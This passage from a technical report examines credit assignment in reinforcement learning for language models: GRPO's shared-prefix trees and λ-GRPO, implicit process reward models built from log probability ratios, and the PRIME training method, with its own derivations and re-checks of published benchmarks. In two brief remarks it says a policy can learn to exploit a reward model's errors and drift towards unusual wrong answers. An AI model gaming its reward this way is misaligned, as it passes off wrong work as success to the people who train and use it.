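If no two rollouts began with the same tokens, the tree would be flat and the theorem would reduce to the fact that GRPO uses outcome rewards. Sullivan and Koller therefore measured the overlap in two training runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. They trained it on OpenRS, a set of mathematics problems, and capped responses at 4,096 tokens. One run used groups of six rollouts for 1,675 steps, and the other used groups of 36 for 275 steps.

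Only 12 of about 6,700 trees were flat with groups of six, and none of 1,100 were flat with groups of 36. This is weak evidence of step-level structure because the test is very easy to pass. A tree stops being flat as soon as two rollouts share a longer prefix than the whole group does. If the first token were equally likely to be any of six, all six rollouts would start differently in only 1.5% of groups. With 36 rollouts and 100 equally likely first tokens, that would happen in about 0.07% of groups, or less than once in 1,100 (calculated for this report). A model that usually starts with one of a few words would produce almost no flat trees, however different its solutions were.

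Sullivan and Koller also measured how many branch points lie between the root and each rollout, and what fraction of each rollout's tokens is in shared stretches. Both increased sharply as accuracy on held-out problems levelled off. They connect this with earlier findings that a policy's choices become more predictable during GRPO training. They plot the token fraction over time but don't give a number for it in the text.

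A rough calculation for this report estimates the likely overlap between a response and the others in its group. Suppose that another rollout that has matched so far has a 95% chance of choosing the same next token. With five other rollouts, the longest match averages about 44 tokens, or 1% of a 4,096-token response. If the chance is 99%, the average rises to about 227 tokens, or 6%. Increasing the group from six to 36 rollouts has less effect: at 95%, the average longest match rises from 44 tokens to about 80. Real text does not have a constant chance of matching, and a policy that has become very predictable could produce much more overlap. For long and varied solutions, though, most of the overlap is probably in the opening.

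The scores GRPO gives to opening words can easily be noise. Suppose three of six rollouts begin with "First" and three with "Okay", the choice has no effect, and the policy succeeds 60% of the time. In 68% of such groups, the two words still get different scores, one positive and one negative (calculated for this report). The tree is non-trivial in the paper's sense, but it contains no information about the solution. Showing that GRPO's hidden scores assess reasoning would require checking whether the forks fall at steps that change the chance of success. Neither the count of flat trees nor the share of overlapping tokens measures this.

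As overlap grows during training, the policy also gets better at the problems, so more groups contain only right answers and every advantage in their trees is zero. For a problem that the policy solves 60% of the time, all six rewards are the same in 5% of groups. At 90%, that rises to 53%. The trees with the most overlap therefore tend to appear where the rewards provide the least training signal.

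### λ-GRPO and the factor K

In the proof, a set of K rollouts contributes K · (P · A_λ − D) to the objective. Sullivan and Koller consider the factor K a flaw. They argue that when A_λ is positive, a stretch shared by the K rollouts gets K times the boost, which makes the policy less likely to explore alternatives. When A_λ is negative, the policy moves away K times as strongly from a stretch that may lead to a good answer. In their example of the second problem, GRPO lowers the probability of JKL even though the only response with full reward begins with it.

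Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of rollouts that share the token. (GRPO-λ is a different method.) The total multiplier for J shrinks from −0.664 to −0.221, while M, which only rollout 3 contains, stays at +1.550. The division needs no extra sampling and almost no computation. It also weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model on shared tokens.

JKL still has a negative score after this change, and the paper acknowledges that λ-GRPO only lessens this part of the problem. But the negative score is probably not an error. After JKL, the policy earned an average reward of 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the group. If those three rollouts are typical, writing JKL less often raises the current policy's average reward, which is what the policy gradient is meant to do. The same update also makes M more likely after JKL. Once the policy writes M often enough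 there, JKL's score turns positive without any correction.

A simplified case shows when this recovery works. A policy begins with J half the time and otherwise gives a response that always earns 0.5. After J, it writes M with probability q and earns 1, or writes something else and earns 0. The best policy always writes J and then M. Suppose training follows the exact gradient in very small steps and each choice has its own parameter. If a is the log-odds of J, then by the time q reaches 0.5, the quantity a + eᵃ has fallen by

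1/(2q₀(1 − q₀)) − 2,

where q₀ is the starting value of q (worked here). If q₀ is 1/3, the probability of J falls from 50% to 47% and then rises towards 1. If q₀ is 5%, it falls to about 0.05% before it can recover. A trainer that samples six rollouts at a time would almost never see J again.

So the concern about exploitation is justified when the best continuation is rare. The problem arises because the gradient measures how to improve the current policy, and a good answer that the policy seldom finds contributes little to its current average. It does not come from a wrong estimate of JKL's credit. Dividing by K would help here by slowing J's decline without changing M's boost, because several rollouts usually share J while M usually appears in only one.

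### What the division gives up

The factor K is necessary in the average update because the expected gradient weights each token by how often the policy chooses it, and a token chosen often appears in many rollouts. Dividing by K removes that weight. K also depends on the token itself and on the contents of the other rollouts, so after the division, the argument that outcome rewards give correct credit on average no longer applies.

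For example, suppose a response can start with X, Y or Z, and the group is large enough to contain all three.

| First token | Probability | Success rate | True advantage | Expected push, plain gradient | Expected push, divided by K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.060 | −0.250 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.35 | +0.035 | +0.325 |

The last two columns show the push on the model's output score for each token, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Under the plain gradient, each push is the token's probability times its advantage. Dividing each token's contribution by how often the policy chooses it makes every token count once. The push for X is then 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.075, where 0.25 is the sum of the three advantages, so X's output score goes down even though X is better than the policy's average choice (calculated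 for this report).

This update still raises the overall success rate because it moves the policy strongly towards Z, but the gain is about 20% smaller than from a plain gradient step of the same size. It also gives rare choices more weight, which could prevent the policy from settling too early on a common one. λ-GRPO is better understood as a change to exploration than as a correction to credit assignment.

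The division also reduces the weight of the tokens whose scores are most reliable. With a success rate of 0.6, the mean outcome of six rollouts has a standard error of 0.20, while a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49. λ-GRPO divides the term for a token by six if all six rollouts share it, and leaves it at full weight if only one rollout contains it. If the aim were to get the most accurate credit from a fixed batch, the shared tokens should get more weight than the others.

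### The benchmark results

Sullivan and Koller compared the two methods on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained each for 1,000 steps with groups of six, both with and without the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They tested the models on five sets of mathematics and science problems. The table gives the average accuracy across the five sets.

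| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | no | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B | yes | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 1B | no | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 1B | yes | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. On a validation set of 125 problems, all four λ-GRPO models also reached a higher peak than their GRPO counterparts, by more than 10% on average and in less than half as many steps.

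Many of the individual differences are small compared with their uncertainty. AIME24, a set of competition problems, has only 30 questions, so an improvement from 0.333 to 0.367 is one more correct answer. The standard errors for the Qwen models on this set are near 0.09. Assuming the two scores in each comparison are independent, only two of the 20 differences exceed two standard errors (calculated for this report). A paired analysis might find more, because both scores come from the same questions. However, the standard errors do not include variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run per method.

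The two clear differences between λ-GRPO and plain GRPO are on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, both for Qwen without the drift penalty. In that setting, plain GRPO made the model worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.0% before training to 76.6%, while λ-GRPO reached 84.6%. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that λ-GRPO avoided a failed run than that it learned better. Its gains over the untrained model on the two benchmarks were 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points, each within one standard error.

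These results do not show whether more accurate credit produced the improvement. A reduced weight on common openings, a weaker drift penalty or a smaller total update could each have affected training. The smaller update may matter little by itself, since Fontana and colleagues find that AdamW, a widely used optimiser, makes training largely insensitive to the overall scale of the rewards. But λ-GRPO changes the relative weights of tokens, and AdamW does not cancel that change. A useful control would divide the weights of the same number of tokens by the same factors, but choose the tokens without regard to the tree.

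Sullivan posted the first version of the paper in September 2025, and the version with Koller passed peer review at ICML in 2026. No independent group appears to have published a replication of λ-GRPO. Sullivan and Koller list larger models and more varied training data as future work.

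## How can a reward model trained only on outcomes score every token?

Yuan and colleagues showed that a reward model can learn to score individual tokens without step labels. Unlike GRPO's hidden scores, the trained model can also be applied to new responses. Their method defines the reward for a whole response as the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to it. This logarithm splits exactly into one term per token, so training on right and wrong final answers also produces token scores. They call such a model an implicit PRM.

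The split guarantees that the token scores agree with the reward the model has learned, but that reward may differ from the true one.

### A reward made from two language models

The log ratio comes from a common training objective, which maximises the expected reward minus β times the policy's drift from a reference model. The trainer chooses β, a positive number. The drift is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes. For a reward R, the best policy is

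π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for R gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Every response to a prompt has the same Z, so the log ratio ranks those responses exactly as R does. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this fact to train a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It raises the log ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

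Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the idea from whole responses to tokens. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so for any trained model π_θ

r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) = Σₜ β log(π_θ(yₜ | sₜ)/π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)).

Each term of the sum is the score of one token. Suppose the reference model is the policy from the pen problem, which writes "65" with probability 0.875 and "75" with probability 0.125. Suppose the trained model writes them with probabilities 0.984 and 0.016. With β = 0.05, "65" scores about +0.006 and "75" about −0.10.

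Rafailov and colleagues show that if the trained model is the best policy for a reward that arrives only at the end, the score of every token except the last is V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ), where V* is the value of a prefix under the objective with the drift penalty. The score is therefore the advantage under the best policy for that objective, whereas the plain policy gradient uses the advantage under the current policy.

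Comparisons between whole responses cannot determine token rewards without some further rule. For any function Φ of the prefix that is zero at the end of every response, adding Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to each token's reward changes the total for every response to a prompt by the same constant. This moves credit between tokens but leaves all the comparisons the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratio form can represent one member of each family of token rewards related in this way, namely the optimal advantages.

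The evidence in "From r to Q*" that a trained model learns useful credit was a visual check. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted two errors into a correct summary, changing a salary offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level job to a management position. The token scores singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers described the result as an early sign that needed larger tests.

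The same formula applies to any model trained by reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, as long as its reference model is available. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* to score steps without training a reward model. They advise against a reference that is very different from the trained model, because general differences between the two then dominate the ratio. They also advise against one that is nearly identical, because the ratio then contains too little signal.

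### Training on right and wrong answers

DPO needs pairs of responses. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that the log-ratio form works with other losses too, including ordinary cross-entropy on single responses. With a label l of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, that loss is

L = −l · log σ(r_θ(y)) − (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(r_θ(y))),

where σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) turns a reward into a probability. Training changes π_θ and keeps π_ref fixed. No label for any step or token appears in the loss.

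A gradient step on this loss moves the parameters in the direction

(l − σ(r_θ(y))) · β · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | sₜ).

Every token in the response gets the same multiplier, as in GRPO. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so r_θ is zero and the multiplier is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If the responses are sampled from the reference model at its ordinary probabilities, the first expected update is β times the plain policy gradient with a baseline of 0.5 (derived here).

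Token scores therefore come to differ in the same way as token credit in the plain policy gradient, through averaging over many responses. The reward model has an advantage over GRPO because it stores these averages in its parameters, so it can combine evidence from different problems and apply it to new responses.

### A prefix's score is an average over its continuations

Let q_t be the sum of the scores of the first t tokens. Proposition 3.1 of Yuan and colleagues says that

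q_t = β log E[exp(r_θ(y)/β)],

where the average is over complete responses y that begin with those t tokens and that the reference model finishes. Their proof works backwards from the last token. There is also a direct proof.

1. Split the response into the prefix and the rest. The ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), which equals exp(r_θ(y)/β), is the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the rest.
2. The ratio for the prefix is exp(q_t/β), which is the same for every continuation, so it can move outside the average.
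3. What remains is the average of π_θ(rest)/π_ref(rest) over continuations from the reference model. Written out, it is Σ π_ref(rest) · π_θ(rest)/π_ref(rest) = Σ π_θ(rest) = 1.
4. The average is therefore exp(q_t/β). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives q_t.

The score of token t is q_t − q_{t−1}, so it measures how much the token changes this average. By the proposition, the token scores are consistent with the whole-response reward, and they can be calculated without sampling continuations.

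The proof uses no labels, and it holds for any two language models as long as the reference gives some probability to everything the other model can write. If a model is trained to prefer "thus" to "so", its token scores are exact prefix values for a reward that favours "thus", but they contain no information about mathematics. A model trained on outcomes is useful only to the extent that r_θ resembles the true outcome reward, including on unfinished and unusual responses that training did not cover. The proposition does not establish this resemblance, which can only be checked by testing the model on new responses.

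Yuan and colleagues describe q_t as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, or Q value. The formula takes the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so it gives extra weight to continuations with high rewards, by an amount that depends on β.

### How β changes the meaning of a score

q_t lies between the average and maximum rewards of the continuations (Proposition 3.2). For a fixed reward function, it approaches the average as β becomes very large and the maximum as β approaches zero. These limits correspond to Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels, respectively. Yuan and colleagues argue that soft labels are too low and hard labels too high, so a score between the two could be more accurate than either.

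The experiments use β = 0.05, which puts the score very close to the maximum. If the reward were exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula would become β log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)), where p is the probability that the reference model succeeds from a given prefix. The table shows values calculated from this formula for this report.

| β | p = 1% | p = 25% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
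| very large | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.357 | 0.828 |
| 0.05 | 0.770 | 0.931 | 0.986 |
| close to 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With β = 0.05, tripling the chance of success from 25% to 75% raises a prefix's score by only 0.055. The score drops to 0.5 only when the chance of success falls to about 1 in 22,000. The score therefore mainly indicates whether success is still possible, and is much less sensitive to how likely it is.

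This changes which step of the pen solution is blamed. The next table uses the invented values from the first section as the reference model's chances of success, again with an exact reward of 0 or 1 (worked here).

| Step | Chance of success after it | Change in that chance | Implicit score, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.004 |
| 2. 4 × 10 = 40 | 0.70 | +0.05 | +0.004 |
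| 3. 60 + 40 = 100 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.007 |
| 4. 100 − 35 = 75 | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.104 |
| 5. 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.885 |

The slip in step 4 stands out clearly from the correct steps before it, but the final line, which removes the last chance of a correction, gets a penalty more than eight times as large. Under the plain definition of advantage, the slip does seven times as much harm as the final line. The two sets of scores differ because they measure different things, and both are correct.

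Multiplying the finished scores by a larger number cannot fix this. With both language models fixed, changing β rescales every score by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. The limits in Proposition 3.2 instead keep the reward function fixed, which means training a different π_θ for each β. The important quantity is the gap between the rewards of right and wrong answers relative to β. Cross-entropy training tends to widen that gap, because the loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident. If right answers scored +3 and wrong ones −3, the gap would be 120 times β instead of 20 times, and the scores would move even closer to the maximum.

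### A ceiling on the reward of right answers

The probabilities of π_θ must sum to 1, so π_θ cannot give a high reward to every correct answer that the reference model already writes often. Let p be the probability that the reference model answers a problem correctly. The following derivation was worked out for this report.

1. Average the ratio π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's right answers. The result is π_θ's total probability of a right answer divided by p, and therefore at most 1/p.
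2. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The average of log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) over right answers is therefore at most log(1/p).
3. Multiplying by β shows that the mean reward of right answers is at most β log(1/p).

For β = 0.05 and p = 0.25, the limit is about 0.07. Rafailov and colleagues give the corresponding result that the mean reward over all the reference model's responses is −β times a KL divergence, so it can never be positive.

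A reward of 0.07 corresponds to σ(r) = 0.517, barely above chance. The mean cross-entropy loss on right answers cannot fall below 0.659, compared with 0.693 before training. The loss on wrong answers has no such limit, because π_θ can make their probabilities arbitrarily small. A well-trained implicit reward model would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones mostly by lowering the rewards of wrong answers. It could still rank responses to the same problem, but σ(r) would not be a calibrated probability that an answer is right.

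The limit also rises with difficulty. It is about 0.005 for a problem the reference model solves 90% of the time and 0.35 for one it solves once in a thousand attempts. Rewards are therefore hard to compare across problems, because a right answer to a hard problem can score far above a right answer to an easy one. A single token can score at most β log(1/π_ref), so a correct token to which the reference model assigns probability 0.9 gets at most 0.005.

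### What finite training data changes

The ceiling limits the mean reward over all the right answers the reference model might write. Training data contain only a few of them, and a long response has such a low probability that π_θ can multiply it many times over while taking almost no probability from other responses. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Making it e⁴⁴ times as likely gives it a reward of 2.2 and σ(r) = 0.90, yet its probability is still only e⁻⁵⁶ (worked here). Cross-entropy loss can therefore approach zero on the training set while right answers newly sampled from the reference model still have a mean reward of at most 0.07 when p = 0.25, so low training loss is weak evidence about scores on new text.

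Finite data also weaken the argument for the token scores. If r_θ were correct for every possible response, Proposition 3.1 would determine the score of every prefix. But the loss depends only on the total scores of the responses in the dataset. A total log ratio of 10 could come from ten tokens contributing 1 each or from one unlikely token contributing 10, and the loss would be the same. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, call the token scores "weakly identified" for this reason and warn that they may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany right answers.

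In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect such errors. They compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which use an added output layer to calculate the reward from the language model's internal representation of the response. They trained both kinds on the same response pairs, starting from the same language models. In one experiment, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

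This happens because raising the probability of one word at a position in a language model's output lowers the combined probability of the others, and synonyms may be among the words that become less likely. An explicit model can raise the reward of both a word and its synonym because their internal representations are similar. Razin and colleagues prove that, when responses are a single token and internal representations are fixed, an implicit model's accuracy never exceeds 50% on words absent from its training data.

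The weakness is specific to changes of wording. In larger tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit models were usually less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but matched or beat them when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. These tests ranked whole responses, so they don't show which token scores are wrong. But a response's total is the sum of its token scores, so if the total depends heavily on wording, the token scores must too.

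Length is another source of error. *LaSeR* (2025) plotted the running sum of log ratios for 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a reasoning model, generated for one AIME problem, with its base model as the reference. The sum rose with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, so the total was an unreliable guide to quality. Part of the trend follows from the definition. When a model scores its own text, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The expected log ratio is never positive when the model scores text from the reference model (derived here). The direction of the length effect can therefore depend on the source of the response. A model exactly optimal for a reward of 0 or 1 would avoid the problem, because its total would take only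 two values per prompt, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

### How well the scores select answers

Yuan and colleagues tested their method on best-of-N selection in December 2024, and their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They trained the reward model on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight responses each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses and served as both the reward model's starting point and the reference model. Three language models generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems. The reward model scored every step, took the lowest step score as the solution's score, and selected the solution with the highest score.

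The table gives accuracy averaged over the three language models and three values of N. NCA and KTO are two other losses for training on good and bad responses. The last column shows how often the reward model solved the problems when used as an ordinary language model.

| Method of selection | Best-of-N accuracy | Own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
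| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, re-implemented | 47.8% | – |
| Reference model's log probability, no reward training | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| No selection (one solution) | 39.1% | – |

The DPO model beat Math-Shepherd in eight of the nine settings and tied in the other. The cross-entropy model won six and lost three. Its average lead of 0.6 points is small, since a single accuracy near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but developing it took only about one thirty-eighth as much computation as developing Math-Shepherd. Scoring with an implicit PRM was slower because it has to run two language models. Ordinary reward models took 67% to 91% as long as the implicit PRM, including the time to generate the solutions.

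So in this test, outcome labels were at least as useful for selecting answers as step labels from sampled continuations, and took much less compute to produce. Extra responses per problem helped more than extra problems. Cross-entropy worked even with one response per problem, where DPO has no pairs to train on. But cross-entropy alone was no better at selecting answers than majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. It did better than voting only when the two were combined by adding the scores of all solutions with the same answer.

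Selecting good solutions does not show that a model's token scores measure credit. The untrained reference model accounts for about 60% of DPO's improvement over a single solution (worked here). Yuan and colleagues also trained a version without any reference model, and it selected solutions just as well, averaging 50.3%. Removing the reference is equivalent to using one that gives every token the same probability. Proposition 3.1 still holds, but the prefix scores then average over continuations made of random tokens, which would almost never solve a problem. Successful selection therefore cannot depend on the prefix scores being realistic estimates of future success (worked here).

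Their explanation for the result also shows a weakness of the ratio. A good step may have a high probability under both models, so dividing by the reference model's probability lowers its score. They consider this useful for training a policy, which needs little further reinforcement to produce such a step, but undesirable for choosing between finished solutions.

They also tested whether step labels would help. After training with DPO, they continued training on Math-Shepherd labels, raising the scores of steps labelled good and lowering those of steps labelled bad. Average accuracy went from 50.4% to 50.1% (recalculated here from the nine individual results). They cautioned against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and a better training method might have made use of them. Moreover, Math-Shepherd labels are themselves based on final answers, so the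 experiment added more outcome information in a different form and did not test human judgements of whether a step is correct.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to implicit reward models. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on nine tasks, such as web shopping and text games, by using them to choose the best of five attempts. The attempts chosen by an implicit model scored 54.7 on average and those chosen by an explicit model scored 61.5, compared with 52.7 for a single attempt without selection. The explicit model was trained on step values from a tree search, which took more effort to collect, and the implicit model was trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

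Gao and colleagues kept the log ratio but changed the loss. Their method divides the running sum at each prefix by the prefix's length and trains the result to predict whether the response will end in a right answer, still using only outcome labels. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, it reached a best-of-N accuracy of 28.1%, compared with 26.3% for the cross-entropy implicit PRM and 25.1% for DPO. These results modestly support the view that training only on totals leaves prefix scores less accurate than they could be.

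### Why did the best selector become worse at mathematics?

The DPO model was the best at choosing solutions, but the accuracy of the solutions it wrote fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. One explanation is that checking an answer and writing one are different skills, even when the same language model does both. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Their implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, yet it never generated a valid route. They also prove that an implicit model can rank every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while making right answers at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as they were before training. Right answers that were extremely rare before training can therefore remain rare.

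That explanation is incomplete for MATH-500, where right answers were already common. If the learned reward ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the trained model's odds of success would be at least as high as the reference model's. With an exact reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.05, the odds would rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Assuming the reported accuracies reflect ordinary sampling, the fall in accuracy to 25.8% means the average ratio π_θ/π_ref was 0.57 over the reference model's right answers and 1.35 over its wrong ones (calculated here).

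A model can have these averages and still select good solutions, because a few extreme ratios can dominate an average. The DPO model probably scores typical solutions well but gives far too much probability to some unusual wrong ones, which rarely appear among the candidates in a best-of-N test. Training a policy against such a reward rewards it for finding those responses, so selecting well from a fixed set is limited evidence that the reward is safe to optimise.

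## How does PRIME train a model with implicit rewards, and where does its gain come from?

PRIME trains a policy with an implicit PRM, which it keeps updating on the policy's own rollouts. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) reports that PRIME beats training on outcome rewards alone. The token scores probably explain less of this gain than the method's name suggests. On average, they change the update mainly by adding a learned score for the whole response, and in the paper's comparison the token-level part had little effect without that score.

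### The algorithm

As a policy trains, it can learn to exploit the errors of a fixed reward model. Updating an explicit PRM to counter this would require new step labels for every batch, whereas an implicit PRM needs only outcome labels, which are already available during training.

PRIME starts with three copies of one language model: the policy π_θ, the implicit PRM π_φ and a frozen reference model π_ref. Each training step then runs as follows.

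1. The policy writes K responses to each prompt. The main experiments use K = 4.
2. A checker gives each response an outcome reward r_o, using the final answer for mathematics and test cases for code.
3. A filter keeps only the prompts that the policy answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. With four responses marked right or wrong, it drops the prompts where all four are right or all four are wrong.
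4. The PRM gives each token a score r_φ(yₜ), which is β times the log ratio of π_φ to π_ref, as in the previous section.
5. The trainer updates the PRM with cross-entropy loss on the outcome rewards.
6. The trainer combines the outcome rewards and token scores into an advantage for each token.
7. The policy takes a clipped PPO update with these advantages.

For token t of response i, the advantage in step 6 is

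Aᵢ,ₜ = [r_o(yᵢ) − mean of r_o over the other responses] + Σ_{s≥t} γ^(s−t) · [r_φ(yᵢ,ₛ) − bᵢ].

The first bracket is the ordinary RLOO advantage, which is the same for every token. The sum is the dense term, which depends on the token's position. The discount factor γ is at most 1 and can give later scores less weight. The baseline bᵢ is the average token score in the other responses. According to its documentation, the released code, *PRIME* (2025), does the same calculation. It averages the implicit rewards to form the baseline, subtracts it at each position, and sums the results from that position onward. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), notes that PRIME, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

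A token's multiplier is therefore the sum of the scores from its position to the end of the response. It can be large and negative even when the token's own score is positive.

At the first step, π_φ and π_ref are identical, so every token score is zero and PRIME is the same as RLOO. The dense term becomes nonzero only as the PRM learns from the rollouts. By default, PRIME scores each batch before updating the PRM on it. Rescoring the batch after the update gave higher PRM accuracy, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

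### How much did PRIME improve the results?

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised for mathematics, on 230,000 worked examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The table compares the percentages of problems solved after 240 steps with PRIME and with RLOO on outcome rewards alone.

| Benchmark | RLOO, outcomes only | RLOO with PRIME |
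|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average as published | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| Average recalculated here | 38.1 | 41.0 |

The published averages differ by 4.1 points. But the seven RLOO scores average 38.1, not the published 36.9, so either that average or one of the scores is wrong. If the individual scores are right, the gain is 2.9 points.

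The improvement is consistent across benchmarks, but its size is uncertain. For the 5.0-point difference on MATH-500, we calculate a standard error of about 2.7 points, treating the two results as independent. The researchers also sampled 16 answers per question on the two smaller competition sets, which gives steadier estimates. PRIME scored 17.3% against 15.4% on AIME and 49.2% against 43.8% on AMC.

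PRIME also learned faster than RLOO, reaching the same training reward in 40% as many steps, which is the basis for the claim of 2.5 times the sample efficiency. Its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step takes longer because the trainer also updates the PRM. The paper's text reports 24% extra time per step, but its timing table lists 680.3 seconds for PRIME and 530.7 for RLOO, a difference of 28%. Even at 28%, PRIME needs about 51% of RLOO's training time to reach the same reward.

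The paper's larger reported gains include the effect of reinforcement learning itself. After 592 steps, the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on the five mathematics benchmarks, 16.7 points above the fine-tuned model it started from. At step 240, RLOO with outcome rewards alone had gained 10.2 points over that starting model, and PRIME had gained 13.5 (calculated here from the individual scores). RLOO therefore achieved about three quarters of PRIME's improvement at that point without token scores.

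PRIME's advantage over RLOO persisted with more computation. It was 3.7% in runs of 800 steps and about 4.4% with 16 rollouts per prompt instead of four. Extra rollouts reduce the noise in the policy gradient, so if PRIME helped only by reducing noise, its advantage should shrink with more rollouts. It did not shrink, but a difference of this size between a few training runs is weak evidence.

### Which parts of the method matter?

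Cui and colleagues first tested whether to initialize the PRM from a copy of the fine-tuned model or from a separate reward model trained on about 500,000 additional examples. The copy worked much better, even though it gave every token a score of zero at the start. They suggest that the separate model did worse because its training data came from other language models and did not resemble the policy's own rollouts.

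They then froze the separately trained PRM. At first it was good at telling right rollouts from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed. PRMs that kept learning from the policy's rollouts became more accurate and led to better policies. This fits the earlier evidence that implicit reward models generalise poorly, which *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also notes. With online updates, the PRM mostly scores text similar to what it has just learned from.

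Accuracy in this test is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response, in which the correct response gets the higher total score. It therefore measures how well the PRM works as an outcome reward model and does not show whether the PRM credits individual tokens correctly.

A larger PRM did not help. PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave a Qwen2.5-7B policy average scores of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Replacing the frozen reference model with the policy that had just generated the rollouts made little difference to the training reward.

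PRIME improved all four reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. REINFORCE, the simplest, is the plain policy gradient without a group baseline. The table shows the published averages on the seven benchmarks after 240 steps.

| Method | Outcomes only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 (38.1 recalculated) | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

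One experiment compares two ways of using the same implicit PRM. The "reward" variant adds the token scores to the return, as PRIME normally does. The "value" variant treats the sum of the scores so far as a prediction of success and subtracts this baseline from the outcome reward. The reward variant clearly raised the training reward above that of plain REINFORCE, and the value variant did not. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better than value models for training language models.

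### What does the dense term add?

The two variants are more alike than this conclusion suggests. The following derivation is this report's own and uses γ = 1, as in the paper's comparison. Let r_φ(y) be the learned score of the whole response and qₜ₋₁ the sum of the token scores before token t.

1. All the token scores add up to r_φ(y), and those before token t add up to qₜ₋₁. The scores from t onward therefore add up to r_φ(y) − qₜ₋₁.
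2. The reward variant gives token t the advantage r_o(y) + r_φ(y) − qₜ₋₁.
3. The value variant gives it the advantage r_o(y) − qₜ₋₁.

The two variants differ only in r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in a response. Both contain qₜ₋₁, the only term that varies from token to token. If distinguishing between tokens were enough to produce the gain, the value variant should have gained too.

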